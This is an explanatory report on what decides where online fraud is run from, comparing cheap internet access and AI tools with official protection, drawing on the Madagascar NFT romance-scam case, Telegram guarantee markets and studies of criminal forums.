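# How cheap internet access and AI change where online fraud is run from

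## How online fraud works and what decides where it is run

Online fraud is theft by deception over the internet or the phone. The thief persuades someone to hand over money, or the codes that open an account. Much of this is desk work, in which people send messages, follow scripts and pass the proceeds to others who launder them. They work from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, rented villas, city flats and prison cells. Over roughly the last ten years, internet access and fluent writing, which they need for this work, have become much cheaper. Mobile and satellite networks have brought affordable internet to places that had little of it, and language models (the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which write, translate and converse in text) now do work that used to need a fluent writer. People who study fraud disagree about whether these changes have created new origins, meaning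 places where the people carrying out a fraud work. Fraud may still move to places where police are weak or bribed, and where criminal groups flee after raids.

On 27 October 2026 US prosecutors announced charges against Chui Kok Wa, a Malaysian national, and five other people over a fraud run from Antananarivo, the capital of Madagascar. Prosecutors allege that Chui led about 20 people who met Americans on dating sites, posed as beautiful women and persuaded their targets to connect cryptocurrency wallets to websites selling fake NFTs, which are digital collectibles bought as investments, according to Greig (2026) in *US indicts Malaysian national after Madagascar scam operation uncovered*. They say Chui supplied the scripts and photographs. The workers' contracts promised them $900 a month plus a percentage of what they each took, and they worked at night because it was then daytime in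 the United States. Prosecutors traced more than $516,695 to 74 victims' wallets. The Justice Department counts about 800 victims in total, according to Starks (2026) in *Prosecutors charge Madagascar scammers in NFT-stealing scheme*.

### The five locations of a fraud

The workers were in Antananarivo, and the victims lived in Maryland, Oregon, Nevada, Minnesota and other states. Chui ran the team, but prosecutors say that accomplices in China coordinated and paid for it, so the bosses were in at least two places. The money went first to wallets that Chui controlled on exchanges such as Binance and then to accounts belonging to people in China. The servers that hosted the fake websites need not be anywhere near the rest of the operation. The Scam Center Strike Force, the Justice Department unit behind the case, works to disable facilities inside the United States that serve compounds in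 Southeast Asia, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force*. The IRS's *Scam Center Strike Force announces results* describes a joint "Disruption Week" in which the unit, technology companies and foreign police shut down servers and hosting linked to the same networks.

Such a spread is common. In October 2026 the Netherlands extradited a Chinese national, Zheng Zhao, to California to answer charges over scam centres in Cambodia that took money from Americans (U.S. Department of Justice, *Chinese National Extradited for Alleged Role in Multimillion-Dollar Cryptocurrency Scam*, 2026). The case could accurately be called a Chinese, Cambodian or American fraud, and each label would suggest a different remedy. Closing a server in Virginia does not affect the place where the workers sit. The price of local internet access and the honesty of the local police affect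 where the workers are based far more than they affect the other four locations, so the workers' location, the origin, is the one that matters here.

Even the place a fraud is run from can be hard to establish. In November Madagascar's justice ministry announced that two of the five Africans whom the United States wants had never entered the country, and that the other three had been there in January 2025 but had not come to the attention of the police or courts. According to the ministry's account, reported by the newspaper Midi Madagasikara and carried by allAfrica as *Madagascar* (2026), Chui was in a Madagascan prison and the five were at large. If the ministry is right about the two, they may have worked for the team from another country. A smartphone and a remote manager are enough for some of this work, according to *Scam Centres* (2026), a policy brief from the Global Initiative Against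 Transnational Organized Crime (GI-TOC), a research organisation in Geneva.

### Forms of fraud and the sites that house them

The Antananarivo scheme is an example of romance-baiting, in which the fraudster builds affection or friendship by message, usually over weeks, and then steers the victim into a fake investment. This takes hours of conversation, so it tends to need many staff. Impersonation is quicker. A caller claims to be a relative in trouble, or to be from the victim's bank or the police, and demands immediate payment, often using bought stolen data to sound genuine. In business email fraud, the thief imitates or takes over a company's email account and gets an employee to pay a real-looking invoice into the wrong bank account. A handful of people can do this, and a single payment may be large. In mobile-money fraud, the thief tricks people into sending money or giving up the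 PIN for an account held with their phone company, a type of account many people in Africa and South Asia use. The thief and the victim usually share a country and a language, so here the five locations can shrink to one or two.

Police in Africa see all of these kinds of fraud. INTERPOL (2026), the international police organisation, surveyed its African member countries, and 36 responded. Online scams (including phishing, the use of fake messages to steal passwords) made up 17 per cent of the cybercrime cases reported in 2025, identity theft and financial fraud 14 per cent, and business email fraud 10 per cent. These shares are based on complaints, which come from where the victims are, so they are a poor guide to where the thieves are.

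Fraud sites vary as much as the schemes do. A scam compound is a guarded site where several fraud companies, often using trafficked workers, rent space, housing and protection from a landlord. The protection consists of bribes or political backing that keep the police away. An outpost is a smaller site abroad run by a single leadership team. The smallest operations are a few people with phones, an internet connection and a list of numbers. GI-TOC describes Nigerian groups in South Africa of up to about half a dozen people in a flat or house, many of them cells of a wider network that shares knowledge and management.

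Larger fraud sites need more protection. People working from a flat can stay out of sight and move if they notice unwanted attention. A compound with its own dormitories cannot hide, and GI-TOC concludes that compounds and big office-based centres depend on high-level political protection. For *Cyber Scam Hubs and Human Trafficking*, Andriyanto, Fioroni and colleagues (2026) asked governments in the Asia-Pacific region where such hubs are located. Of the 17 that answered, 71 per cent named urban centres and 53 per cent named border areas, which often coincide with special economic zones, districts where a state relaxes its ordinary rules to attract business. Those zones offer space, internet access and light oversight. Bribes there persuade officials to ignore the fraud and also help operators get building permits, land and telecommunications access and move workers across borders.

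Judging by size alone, the 13 sites that US prosecutors visited in Antananarivo look like outposts, although the prosecutors call them all "compounds". Greig reports 400 arrests across the operation, and a September dispatch from Radio France Internationale, published as allAfrica's *Madagascar* (2026), gives 500. That is 30 to 40 arrests a site, and Chui's own team had about 20 people. The centres in Dubai look similar in size. Police there arrested 275 people in an April operation that dismantled at least nine centres, according to the IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests* (2026). That is about 30 arrests a centre, in one of the best-connected cities in the world.

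### Who is online, and who has only just arrived

As Dubai shows, fraud can be run from places that are not newly connected. Still, if cheap access matters, it should matter most where it is recent, and the figures on internet use are fairly good. The latest annual estimate from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, is that 6.3 billion people, or 76 per cent of the world's population, are online (ITU 2026). The ITU also revised its 2025 figure from 6 billion to 6.1 billion, a change half as large as the year's growth, so small year-to-year changes are not very reliable. The gap between rich and poor countries is far larger than any such error, with 93 per cent of people using the internet in high-income countries and 32 per cent in low-income ones.

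ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025) puts the share of Africans who are online at 36 per cent, and INTERPOL puts their number at about 570 million. *Africa's Digital Progress Accelerates* (2026), from the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, gives a lower share of 28 per cent because it counts only people who go online with their own device. Worldwide, GSMA (2026) counts 4.8 billion such users, of whom about 160 million joined in 2025, down from 190 million the year before.

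A region counts as newly connected if affordable access, by mobile network, cable or satellite, has become common there only in about the last ten years. Signal coverage is a poor guide to this. At least a 3G network reaches 97 per cent of the world's people, and mobile broadband reaches 92 per cent of Africans, but most of those Africans do not use it, largely because of price. In the median least developed country (a UN category for the poorest states), a basic mobile data plan costs 6.1 per cent of average income, three times the usual 2 per cent affordability target. In sub-Saharan Africa, the cheapest internet phone cost the poorest fifth of people 76 per cent of a month's income at the end of 2025. The GSMA expects that to get worse because demand from AI data centres has driven up the price of memory chips.

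Hardly any low-income country is newly connected as a whole, but particular cities, towns and districts in these countries are, as is the countryside of some middle-income countries. The median landlocked developing country and the median small island state both met the 2 per cent target for the first time in 2026, so towns in these groups of countries may well be newly connected. In the least developed countries, the number of users grew by 7.4 per cent in 2025. At that pace it doubles in a little under ten years, so perhaps half of the people online there first connected within the past decade.

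National averages for internet access are a better guide to fraud by residents than to fraud by foreign teams. For residents to take up fraud themselves, many of them need phones and data they can afford. A foreign team in a rented villa needs only one good connection, which it can bring with it, so it can work in a district where nearly everybody else is offline. US officials say they have seized terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, in raids in Southeast Asia and Africa.

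### A sum that decides location

Whoever picks the place, a syndicate (an organised criminal group that runs fraud in one or more countries) or two cousins with a phone, faces roughly the same sum:

gain = takings − (labour + connection + tools + protection) − (chance of a shutdown × loss from a shutdown)

Takings are what victims pay over a period such as a year. Labour covers wages, commissions and housing or, for people working for themselves, the income they give up to commit fraud. Connection is internet service and devices. Tools are the scripts, stolen data, fake websites, translation and money laundering, much of which a beginner can now buy or rent ready-made, a trade known as fraud-as-a-service. Protection is bribes. The last part is the expected loss, which is the probability that the police close the site in that period times what the operator would lose if they did, such as equipment,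 frozen wallets, trained staff and perhaps liberty.

The Antananarivo case allows a rough check on one term, wages. Twenty workers at $900 a month would cost $216,000 over a full year, about two-fifths of the $516,695 that investigators traced. The true share could be much higher or lower, since the wage figure excludes commissions, the team may have run for less than a year, and it probably took money that nobody has traced. Even so, wages are unlikely to have been a trivial cost.

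Nobody has published a full set of these figures for real sites, so the ones in the table are invented, in arbitrary units.

| Invented case | Takings | Labour | Connection | Tools | Protection | Chance of shutdown | Loss from shutdown | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly connected town, before cheap access | 60 | 20 | 25 | 20 | 0 | 0.10 | 100 | −15 |
| The same town, after | 60 | 20 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0.10 | 100 | +15 |
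| Protected compound | 100 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0.05 | 200 | +20 |
| The same compound in a crackdown | 100 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0.30 | 200 | −30 |

In the first row, costs are 65 and the expected loss from a shutdown is 0.1 × 100 = 10, so the town's fraudsters would lose 15. They would lose 5 even if the police never came, so lax policing alone could not have started fraud there. When the cost of a connection falls from 25 to 5 and the cost of tools from 20 to 10, the same people make a profit of 15. The cheaper connection alone would have given them a profit of 5, but with only the cheaper tools they would still have lost 5. Policing can now determine whether fraud is profitable, because a shutdown chance above 0.25 would wipe out the profit.

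The compound, by contrast, still makes 5 when its connection costs 25 instead of 10, because its takings are large enough to absorb the increase. It cannot absorb the loss of its protection from shutdown. It breaks even when the chance of shutdown is 0.15 and loses 30 when the chance is 0.30.

Three views of what decides where fraud is run emphasize different costs. The access view is that cheaper internet connections and tools let fraud start in places that were previously shut out. The protection view is that fraud settles where bribes are cheap and a shutdown is unlikely, and that technology is secondary. The automation view is that AI will reduce the number of workers needed until their location hardly matters.

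The sum simplifies the business because its terms affect one another. Paying for protection lowers the chance of a shutdown, and a bigger site brings in more money but draws more attention. The person who chooses the place also doesn't bear every loss. Madagascan police arrested about 40 Chinese leaders among the 400, and the authorities sent them to China or let them go before the FBI could interview them. At least 15 workers who say that Chui trafficked and abused them are believed to be in Madagascan jails. The leaders sent to China may still face prosecution there, since GI-TOC notes that China has indicted tens of thousands of people for online scams after their return from Southeast Asia.

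### Displacement and local entry

A place can become an origin of fraud in two ways, which much reporting does not distinguish. In displacement, an existing operation moves there because of pressure in its old location. In local entry, people there take up fraud without an outside syndicate setting it up.

The calculation also differs between a displaced syndicate and a local entrant. A syndicate compares places. In the invented example, it normally stays in the compound, which is worth 20 to it, against 15 for the connected town. Under the crackdown the compound falls to −30, and the town becomes worth moving to if the move costs less than 15. Without the cheap connection, the town would still be at −15 and the syndicate would do better to quit. The move in this example therefore depends on both the crackdown and the cheap connection, and neither can be singled out as the real cause. (A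 real syndicate would bring its own staff, tools and satellite link, so the town's old costs might not have stopped it.) A local entrant has nothing to move and compares fraud with the honest work available nearby, so a fall in the price of data can make fraud the better option even without a raid anywhere.

On present evidence, the fraud run from Antananarivo was displaced from Cambodia. Prosecutors say the scheme moved to Madagascar in 2025 after police takedowns in Cambodia. War can also displace a syndicate. Three Brazilians told FBI agents that they had answered online job adverts, ended up in Cambodian compounds and gone on to Antananarivo in May 2026 because of the war between Cambodia and Thailand. Chinese nationals ran most of the sites, and Madagascar had extradited 148 of them to China by the time of the AFP report in The Standard, *Scam centres relocated from Cambodia operate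 in Madagascar*. The five workers whom the United States charged alongside Chui come from Cameroon, Rwanda, Kenya and Uganda. The case shows that outsiders could run a fraud from Madagascar, but it is no evidence that cheap internet has drawn Madagascans into it.

Other cases are harder to classify. The U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Scam Center Strike Force Takes Major Actions Against Southeast Asian Scam Centers* that prosecutors had charged two Chinese nationals who managed a compound in Myanmar and tried to open another in Cambodia. This was displacement if police or soldiers were closing in on the first site, but expansion if business was good and they wanted a second. US Attorney Jeanine Pirro was talking about the expansion of groups with links to China when she promised to follow the scammers "to Africa, India, Europe", in a Justice Department release that Alaska Native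 News reprinted as *Scam Center Strike Force Expands Reach to Target Global Crime Syndicates* (2026). INTERPOL's remark that cybercrime flourishes in Africa where digital adoption outpaces law and policing would apply equally to a syndicate looking for weak police and a local beginner with a first smartphone.

A syndicate's outpost can usually be told from a local entrant by who pays the rent, where the money ends up, whether the first site opened soon after a raid elsewhere, and whether the leaders had run scams in another country before. An outpost that hires local staff is still an outpost, because the syndicate set it up. Workers who return home are harder to classify. Tens of thousands are returning from the compounds of Southeast Asia, many with a criminal stigma that shuts them out of ordinary jobs, and GI-TOC warns that some may set up their own operations. Repatriated workers in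 India and China have already gone back to scamming. Someone who learns to scam in a Cambodian compound and then opens a two-room office in their home town is a local entrant, but one trained by a syndicate.

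## The view that cheap internet and AI open fraud to new places

The access view is mostly about beginners, who don't have the knowledge of scripts and software, or the possible money-moving contacts, that people bring home from a compound. A would-be fraudster in a provincial town used to need an internet connection good enough to reach victims abroad, the skill to build a fake website, enough fluency in the victim's language to pass for a banker or a lover, and contacts who would supply stolen data and launder the takings. Lacking any one of these was enough to keep a person out, however lax the local police. Supporters argue that a beginner can now buy all four cheaply.

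### Four barriers, each now with a low price

A fraudster needs all four, so making three of them cheaper may change little until the last becomes cheaper too. Home-grown fraud could then go from almost none to plenty within a few years without any change in the local police, as it did in the invented town.

A data plan or a share of a satellite link provides the internet connection, and rented software replaces technical skill. A language model can draft emails from a fake banker or messages from a fake lover, although how well it does this in each language is a separate question. Markets on the messaging app Telegram partly replace personal contacts, because their operators hold deposits from sellers, which lets strangers deal with each other.

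The argument is stronger for poor places, where a small income is worth more. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) studied cybercriminal forums and found that small schemes built on AI-written text, such as mass-produced e-books, often earned only a few hundred dollars a week. That is little money in London, but someone working alone and making $300 a week would earn about $1,300 a month, more than the basic wage of Chui's recruits in Antananarivo. The comparison is loose, because selling e-books is not in itself fraud and forum members may exaggerate their earnings. Still, a scheme that earns too little to interest people in a rich country could provide a good living elsewhere.

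International police and researchers support parts of this argument. INTERPOL wrote in 2026 that in many parts of Africa "cybercrime flourishes where digital adoption outpaces legislation, technical capacity" and police access to digital evidence. That explanation relies on weak states as much as on new internet connections. INTERPOL also wrote that criminal services sold on the dark web let "even low-skill actors" mount serious attacks. This is closer to the argument about access, but it concerns who can attack and does not address where they live.

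GI-TOC agrees that reaching victims has become cheap, but does not conclude that this decides where fraud settles. In the summary of its March research report on scam centres (Global Initiative, 2026), it writes that technology lets scammers "reach victims around the world at minimal cost" and that small operations can be highly effective. But it lists technology and bought-in criminal services as only one of six things that help scam centres grow, alongside political protection, money, people, networks and geopolitics. It expects the centres to spread into more places, "especially in areas where governance is weak".

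### Who sells what

A scam operator needs people to target, a means of reaching and deceiving them, and a way to move the money out. Tom Robinson, co-founder of the blockchain analysis firm Elliptic, describes the trade in these terms in *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams*, a 2026 commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI. Different merchants meet each need. Some sell personal data from breaches, social media or data brokers. Others sell SIM cards, social media accounts and fake investment websites. Launderers offer bank accounts in other people's names, cryptocurrency transfers and gambling accounts to pass the money through. A few merchants sell tasers and electrified shackles, which suggests that scam compounds are among the regular customers.

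Smaller shops cater more directly to beginners. Analysts at the security company Rapid7 have monitored several, according to IntelFusions' *Fraud shops scatter to Telegram after big takedowns* (2026). Together these shops sell manuals, servers for bulk email, stolen logins, access to other people's computers, phone numbers, and the personal or business data that thieves use to cash out. Rapid7 cites an estimate that one of them has sold hundreds of millions of accounts.

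Much of the trade in criminal software is in rentals. Hughes and colleagues trace this to early criminal software that buyers could not set up without help. Sellers found they could make money by helping, and then that they could make more by combining the tool and the help into a service. Phishing kits, which are ready-made fake login pages with software that collects whatever victims type, suit this model well because the renter does not have to understand the kit, and the owner has a reason to keep it working so that the rent continues.

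A thief who pays a stranger in advance for stolen data can't go to court if the data never arrives. Guarantee markets, also known as escrow markets, address this problem. They are networks of chat groups, mostly in Chinese and mostly on Telegram, whose operator acts as an intermediary between buyers and sellers. A vendor first gives the operator a deposit in USDT, a cryptocurrency that Tether issues and aims to keep at one dollar. Customers also pay in USDT. If the goods don't arrive, the operator can compensate the customer from the vendor's deposit. The operator also assures vendors that they will be paid, as Reddick (2026) explained in *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy*.

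Becoming a vendor on a guarantee market costs little. Most vendors deposit between a few hundred and a thousand USDT, according to Recorded Future's *Inside Tajin Group's Phishing and Money Laundering Network* (2026), a profile of one seller of phishing and laundering services. Tajin claimed to have deposited 208,848 USDT, and a large deposit usually indicates a large business. The operators let a vendor trade on only one market at a time, so Tajin stopped work on Dabai in April 2026 before it opened on Xinbi in May.

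The guarantee is limited by the size of the vendor's deposit. A customer who pays 5,000 USDT to a vendor with 500 on deposit can recover at most a tenth of the money from that deposit, and less if other customers also have claims on it. Small purchases from large vendors are fairly safe, so the guarantee protects a beginner buying a list of phone numbers better than one who needs somebody to launder $50,000.

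### The largest markets and their closures

The first very large marketplace was Huione Guarantee, which opened in 2021 as part of a Cambodian conglomerate with close links to the country's ruling family. Robinson estimates that it handled at least $31 billion in transactions. Silk Road, the best-known drug market of the early dark web, handled $216 million. Laundering is a large part of the business, so Huione's total doesn't show how many fake websites people bought. The total probably includes the dirty money passing through launderers' wallets, in which case it far exceeds what the merchants earned.

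In May 2025 the US Treasury moved to cut off Huione's parent group from the American financial system, and Telegram banned thousands of Huione's channels. Huione's market announced that it was closing, and its merchants moved straight to Tudou Guarantee, a rival in which Huione owned a 30 per cent stake. By late June Tudou's user numbers had more than doubled and its inflows matched Huione's before the ban, according to Elliptic data in CryptoSlate's *Dark market activity on Telegram persists despite $27B Huione ban*.

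Telegram banned the channels of a third market, Xinbi Guarantee, in the same sweep, but Xinbi opened new ones and kept operating. Its inflows nearly doubled to $8.9 billion by late 2025, while Huione's fell by almost 100 per cent and Tudou's by more than 70 per cent, according to TRM Labs' *Xinbi Marketplace Remains Active with USD 17.9 Billion in Total Volume*. Tudou's fall is hard to reconcile with Elliptic's account of the market growing as Huione's customers moved there. The growth may have been brief, or the two firms may assign wallets differently, since both infer who owns them.

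Tudou stopped trading in its public Telegram groups in January 2026, after handling over $12 billion, according to The Hacker News' *Tudou Guarantee Marketplace* (2026). Robinson later raised that figure to $14.6 billion and attributed the closure to pressure from Chinese police. Trade shifted again, and Xinbi was soon handling $35 million a day. Telegram defended its decision to stop banning such markets by saying they give Chinese users a way around their government's limits on moving money abroad.

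On 9 September 2026 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Xinbi, and the Justice Department announced a warrant to seize its Telegram channels. Reddick reported that Xinbi had by then processed at least $24 billion and had more than 4,600 vendors. The authorities also took $52.8 million from 52 wallets, roughly a day and a half of trade at Xinbi's earlier pace. Its administrators told users they would switch to a different dollar-linked cryptocurrency that is harder to seize. Robinson told Reddick that the administrators would probably try to relaunch but would find it "very challenging".

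This record mostly supports the access view. The closures of 2025 interrupted supply for weeks at most, and the goods stayed on sale. Beginners may still be worse off, because IntelFusions reports that buyers have scattered from big markets to specialist shops, Telegram channels and private deals. A private deal comes with no deposit, so a beginner can still buy the tools but will find it harder to trust the stranger selling them.

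### What a beginner still cannot easily buy

Laundering is for sale, but not as a product that is ready to use. Some evidence comes from Dread, an English-language forum on the Tor network, which hides its users' locations. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) covers 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine of Dread's fraud boards, dating from February 2018 to January 2026. It sorts the boards into six stages of a fraud, from getting tools to cashing out, and counts the replies and the mentions of AI in each.

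| Stage | Posts and comments | Median replies per post | Mentions of AI | Share mentioning AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tools | 65,332 | 3 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Stolen card data | 102,059 | 3 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Fraud techniques | 171,290 | 3 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Forged identity | 16,645 | 2 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Attacks on banks | 6,467 | 2 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Laundering | 11,231 | 4 | 5 | 0.04% |

Posts about laundering drew the most replies. Sundriyal and colleagues suggest that each laundering problem involves its own mix of currencies, countries and deadlines, so a general manual is not enough, and that a mistake can get an account frozen or leave a trail for the police. They also say that people on a small board may just talk more, and their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

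Experienced groups have trouble with the money too. Despite its deposit, Tajin was constantly looking for partners with working payment channels, and it complained to its followers about stolen-card suppliers it no longer trusted.

Trust is even harder for newcomers to find. Hughes and colleagues saw a marked rise in 2026 in forum members cheating one another, typically by selling access to AI subscriptions that did not exist. People who arrive with a little money and no reputation are likely targets. The biggest guarantee markets are also Chinese-language businesses, and the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Cracks Down on Transnational Criminal Organization Behind Cyber Scam Operations* describes Xinbi as a platform that Chinese cybercriminals use extensively. A young man in Kampala with a phone and a translation app could in principle shop there, but he would be dealing with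 people who share slang and customs and have no reason to vouch for him.

Activity on Dread fits the view that fraud takes time to learn. Only 89 of the forum's 50,761 accounts were active in all three later stages (forged identity, attacks on banks, and laundering) and at least one earlier stage. Their median time on the forum was more than two years. The 91 per cent of accounts that wrote in at most two stages had a median span of activity of under a day. Some of those people may have got what they came for, while others presumably gave up.

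### Having the tools and succeeding with them

Critics of the access view object that buying tools does not guarantee making money with them. After the barrier to entry, a criminal business must get past several other obstacles. Hughes and colleagues take a list of these from Anderson and colleagues, which includes bottlenecks that stop the business growing, defenders who fight back, and saturation, when too many people are working the same trick. Cheap tools lower the barrier to entry for everybody at once, which brings saturation closer. If newcomers crowd in and victims grow wary, takings fall. In the invented town, a fall from 60 to 45 would cancel the gain.

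Generative AI is the best place to test this, because it is the newest tool and the one people expect most from. Hughes and colleagues searched CrimeBB, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels. They found 97,895 threads containing AI-related words, dated from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to December 2025. The search terms included "model" and "prompt", so many of the threads had little to do with AI. Two researchers then closely analysed about 3,200 threads, some chosen at random, some by topic, and some by a language model running on their own machines. One of them read over 20,000 further discussions. They later extended the sample to 10 July 2026, which brought it to 175,290 threads, and closely read another 575.

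Forum members were excited about AI, but there was little sign that it was letting beginners in. Chatbots advertised as built for crime attracted long threads of speculation and requests for free access, but hardly anyone described doing anything useful with one. The makers of one such product admitted that it was just an unrestricted version of an ordinary chatbot. Members who already knew how to program reported saving time on routine code. Novices tended to get programs they could not repair, and more experienced members mocked them for it. From January 2026, forum members took up AI coding tools in large numbers, much as legitimate software firms did, and their complaints changed. People now announced a finished project and then complained that they could not make money from it.

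This result weakens the part of the access view that rests on AI more than the part that rests on rental. According to Hughes and colleagues, technical skill was no longer much of an obstacle by the time chatbots arrived, because people could already use ready-made scripts and rented services. If so, AI could do little to reduce that obstacle further. A supporter of the access view can accept this and still argue that fraud mainly opened to new places earlier, through fraud-as-a-service and cheap connections.

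Fraud was the area where AI had caught on. Members used it to write website text in bulk, run social media bots, and produce messages and pictures for romance scams. The work was still laborious, because people edited, copied and "humanised" the output by hand. Some complained that potential victims had become suspicious of anything automated, or had turned to AI companions instead. A few had gone back to having fewer, more personal conversations at higher prices. This takes patience and fluency, so somebody who has just bought a kit gains little advantage.

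Sundriyal and colleagues used a simpler method on Dread, counting uses of 32 AI-related expressions. These appeared in 1,102 posts and comments, 0.30 per cent of the total. Mentions rose from about 1.4 a month before ChatGPT to about 29 a month after it, but the hacking board accounted for 62 per cent of them. The laundering board had five. Its small size does not explain the low count, because it would have had about 15 at the average rate of all the boards other than hacking.

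Word counts are a fair guide to what Dread's members find worth discussing, but a poor guide to what they do, because they miss people who use AI without mentioning it. Someone who asks a chatbot to polish a message to a victim has no reason to report this on a forum. Dread's boards also concentrate on stolen cards, refunds and bank accounts, where fluent conversation matters less than it does in romance-baiting.

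Supporters mainly reply that forums are the wrong place to look, because organised groups train their own staff and do not need advice from strangers. Hughes and colleagues accept that their sample, drawn from forums open to anyone, leaves out invitation-only groups and larger criminal organisations. They think that serious use of cloned voices and fake video may be confined to more professional groups. Victims do report cloned voices and fake video. Sundriyal and colleagues cite FBI figures of more than 22,000 complaints about AI-enabled fraud in 2025, with losses above $893 million.

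Hughes and colleagues answer that if criminals had found something that worked, others would by now be selling it on the forums, as happened with earlier tools. That is reasonable for the forums, but a trade of this kind does exist on the guarantee markets, where vendors on Xinbi advertised deepfake technology alongside stolen data and laundering. These adverts don't prove that the technology works, and deepfakes are a small part of what is listed there. But they do show that the absence of a market on English-language forums is weak evidence about Chinese-speaking syndicates.

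The reply supports the access view less than it seems to, because high barriers never shut out syndicates with their own trainers and launderers. If these syndicates gain the most from AI, the technology is making established operations more productive, wherever they are, and a beginner in a newly connected town faces stronger competition for the same victims. Testing the access view requires evidence about such beginners, but those who appear on open forums are mainly people who read English and look for other criminals online. Somebody who learns from a cousin, or from a group chat in Hausa or Malagasy, would not appear in either study.

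## The view that fraud settles where officials protect it

The protection view starts with large operations, which are easier to find than beginners. The biggest known sites are concentrated in a few districts of Southeast Asia, even though most of the world's people are online and fraudsters could work from almost any city. According to INTERPOL (2025), traffickers had taken people from 66 countries into online scam centres by March 2025, and 74 per cent of the victims in five years of its notices ended up in Southeast Asia. Sims (2025), in *Policies and Patterns*, a report for the modern-slavery researchers Humanity Research Consultancy, estimates that more than 350,000 people work in fraud in Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos. INTERPOL's figures leave out people who do the work willingly, so they are better evidence about compounds than about fraud as a whole.

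Supporters of the view say that these districts share officials or armed groups who tolerate fraud in return for money. The border between Thailand and Myanmar shows why they think so. Shwe Kokko and KK Park, two of the best-known compounds, stand on the Myanmar side, across from the Thai town of Mae Sot. According to *Cybercrimes, Human Trafficking, and Cryptocurrency in Southeast Asia's Special Economic Zones* (Bruno, 2026), they have relied on electricity, internet connections and supplies from Thailand. If the operators had needed a good connection most, they would have done better to stay in Thailand. Myanmar offered them land that a militia rents out and guards.

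On this view, technology matters, but less than official protection. Loughlin (2025) argues that the platforms now carrying the region's illicit money "did not replace older forms of corruption; they extended them".

### The six force multipliers

GI-TOC's six "force multipliers" are resources that let a small local site reach victims and move money worldwide. GI-TOC does not rank them, but a syndicate can take some to a new place far more easily than others.

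Fraud networks can move to new places easily. A syndicate can open a branch without setting up a smuggling route or winning territory, and if police close one site, the others carry on. Technology and criminal services are even easier to move, since the Telegram markets serve customers anywhere and internet calls cost little at any distance. Money laundering may involve a courier at the victim's door, a borrowed bank account or a cryptocurrency broker, none of which needs to be near the callers. A site can hire workers locally, bring in trafficked ones or attract returning emigrants. Some Turkish scammers, for example, returned from living in Germany with excellent German.

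Geopolitics is tied more closely to place because it affects which foreign police can reach a site. Russia and Ukraine have no police cooperation, so fraudsters in either country can rob people in the other with little fear of extradition, and some call this patriotic. Even a tolerant government may not accept fraud against certain victims. *Scammers' Paradise?* (2026), GI-TOC's study of eight former Soviet countries, reports that call centres in Georgia grew wary of targeting Germans after German investigators came to Tbilisi to handle a case themselves. It suggests that some centres probably still target them, because German victims are so lucrative.

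Political protection is the hardest of the six to move. It ranges from small bribes to a local police officer to arrangements with ministers and generals. A syndicate can take its scripts, laptops and managers to a new location, but it has to find officials there who will protect it.

### Why large sites pay more for protection

A compound cannot be kept secret, partly because so many outsiders have to know about it. *The Business of Exploitation* (Amerhauser and Thill, 2025), a study for GI-TOC, found that many of the cooks, cleaners and builders who come and go every day are aware of what happens inside. Landlords, utility companies and border guards may also notice. A local constable can ignore a house, but cannot stop a ministry from raiding a compound that the whole district knows about. Operators therefore tend to buy protection from several providers at once, including the property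 owner, private guards, the police and sometimes an armed group. Lower-ranking officials usually have to pass part of each bribe to their superiors.

Larger operations can also afford protection more easily. A Vietnamese man trafficked to a compound in O'Smach, Cambodia, alleged that its manager paid the local police $30,000 a month. That would be $60 per worker in a compound of 500, but $5,000 each for six people working from a flat.

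### What a compound earns and pays

Amerhauser and Thill drew on work by 14 researchers and local partners in the first half of 2024, mostly about Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and the Philippines. They interviewed people who had worked for scam centres and money launderers, as well as bankers, journalists and campaigners. The amounts below come from separate cases, so they cannot be combined to give the accounts of a typical compound.

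| Payment | From and to | Reported amount |
|---|---|---|
| Base wage | Fraud company to worker | $300–700 a month, where it pays at all |
| Price of a worker | One company to another, or to a trafficker | $1,000–15,000 in Cambodia; up to $10,000 in Myanmar |
| Exit penalty | Worker to company | $1,500–22,000 at some compounds in Myanmar |
| Ransom | Family to company, usually through a broker | $3,000–100,000 |
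| Police bribe | Manager to local police | $30,000 a month at one Cambodian compound (alleged) |
| Militia "tax" | Workers in Shwe Kokko to the militia | $248 each in 2024 |
| Satellite internet | Company to Starlink | $140–500 a month for a business plan |

The table omits rent because nobody has published reliable figures for it. Fraud companies rent rooms, floors or whole buildings in casinos, hotels, blocks of flats and business parks, some of which belong to local politicians or their associates. Experts told Amerhauser and Thill that tenants probably pay in cash or through payment apps. Compound owners can also earn money from the workers. Some compounds pay wages onto prepaid cards that work only on the premises, and charge inflated prices for food and medical care. One worker spent an entire $600 monthly salary repaying debt to the employer while working 70 hours a week.

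The prices companies pay for workers help explain why they pay so much for protection. A company would not spend $10,000 on someone it could replace for $500 a month unless that person brought in far more than a wage or recruits were very scarce. If a company holds 200 workers who would each cost $5,000 to replace, a raid that frees them costs it $1 million, before counting equipment or frozen wallets. Paying the police $30,000 a month is then worthwhile if it lowers the monthly chance of such a raid by more than three percentage points.

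Internet access is a small expense by comparison. The alleged bribe in O'Smach would pay for at least 60 of the most expensive Starlink business plans in the table. A drop in data prices that could bring a beginner into fraud would barely change a compound's budget.

Profits are harder to estimate because no compound's full accounts are public. In 2023 the average victim transfer was $4,593 in romance scams, compared with $948 in impersonation scams, and romance victims often pay several times. Launderers then take a large share. Bruno cites an operator linked to Huione, the Cambodian group behind the guarantee market, that agreed to handle $2 million in stolen money for $210,000 (10.5 per cent), equal to seven months of the alleged police bribe.

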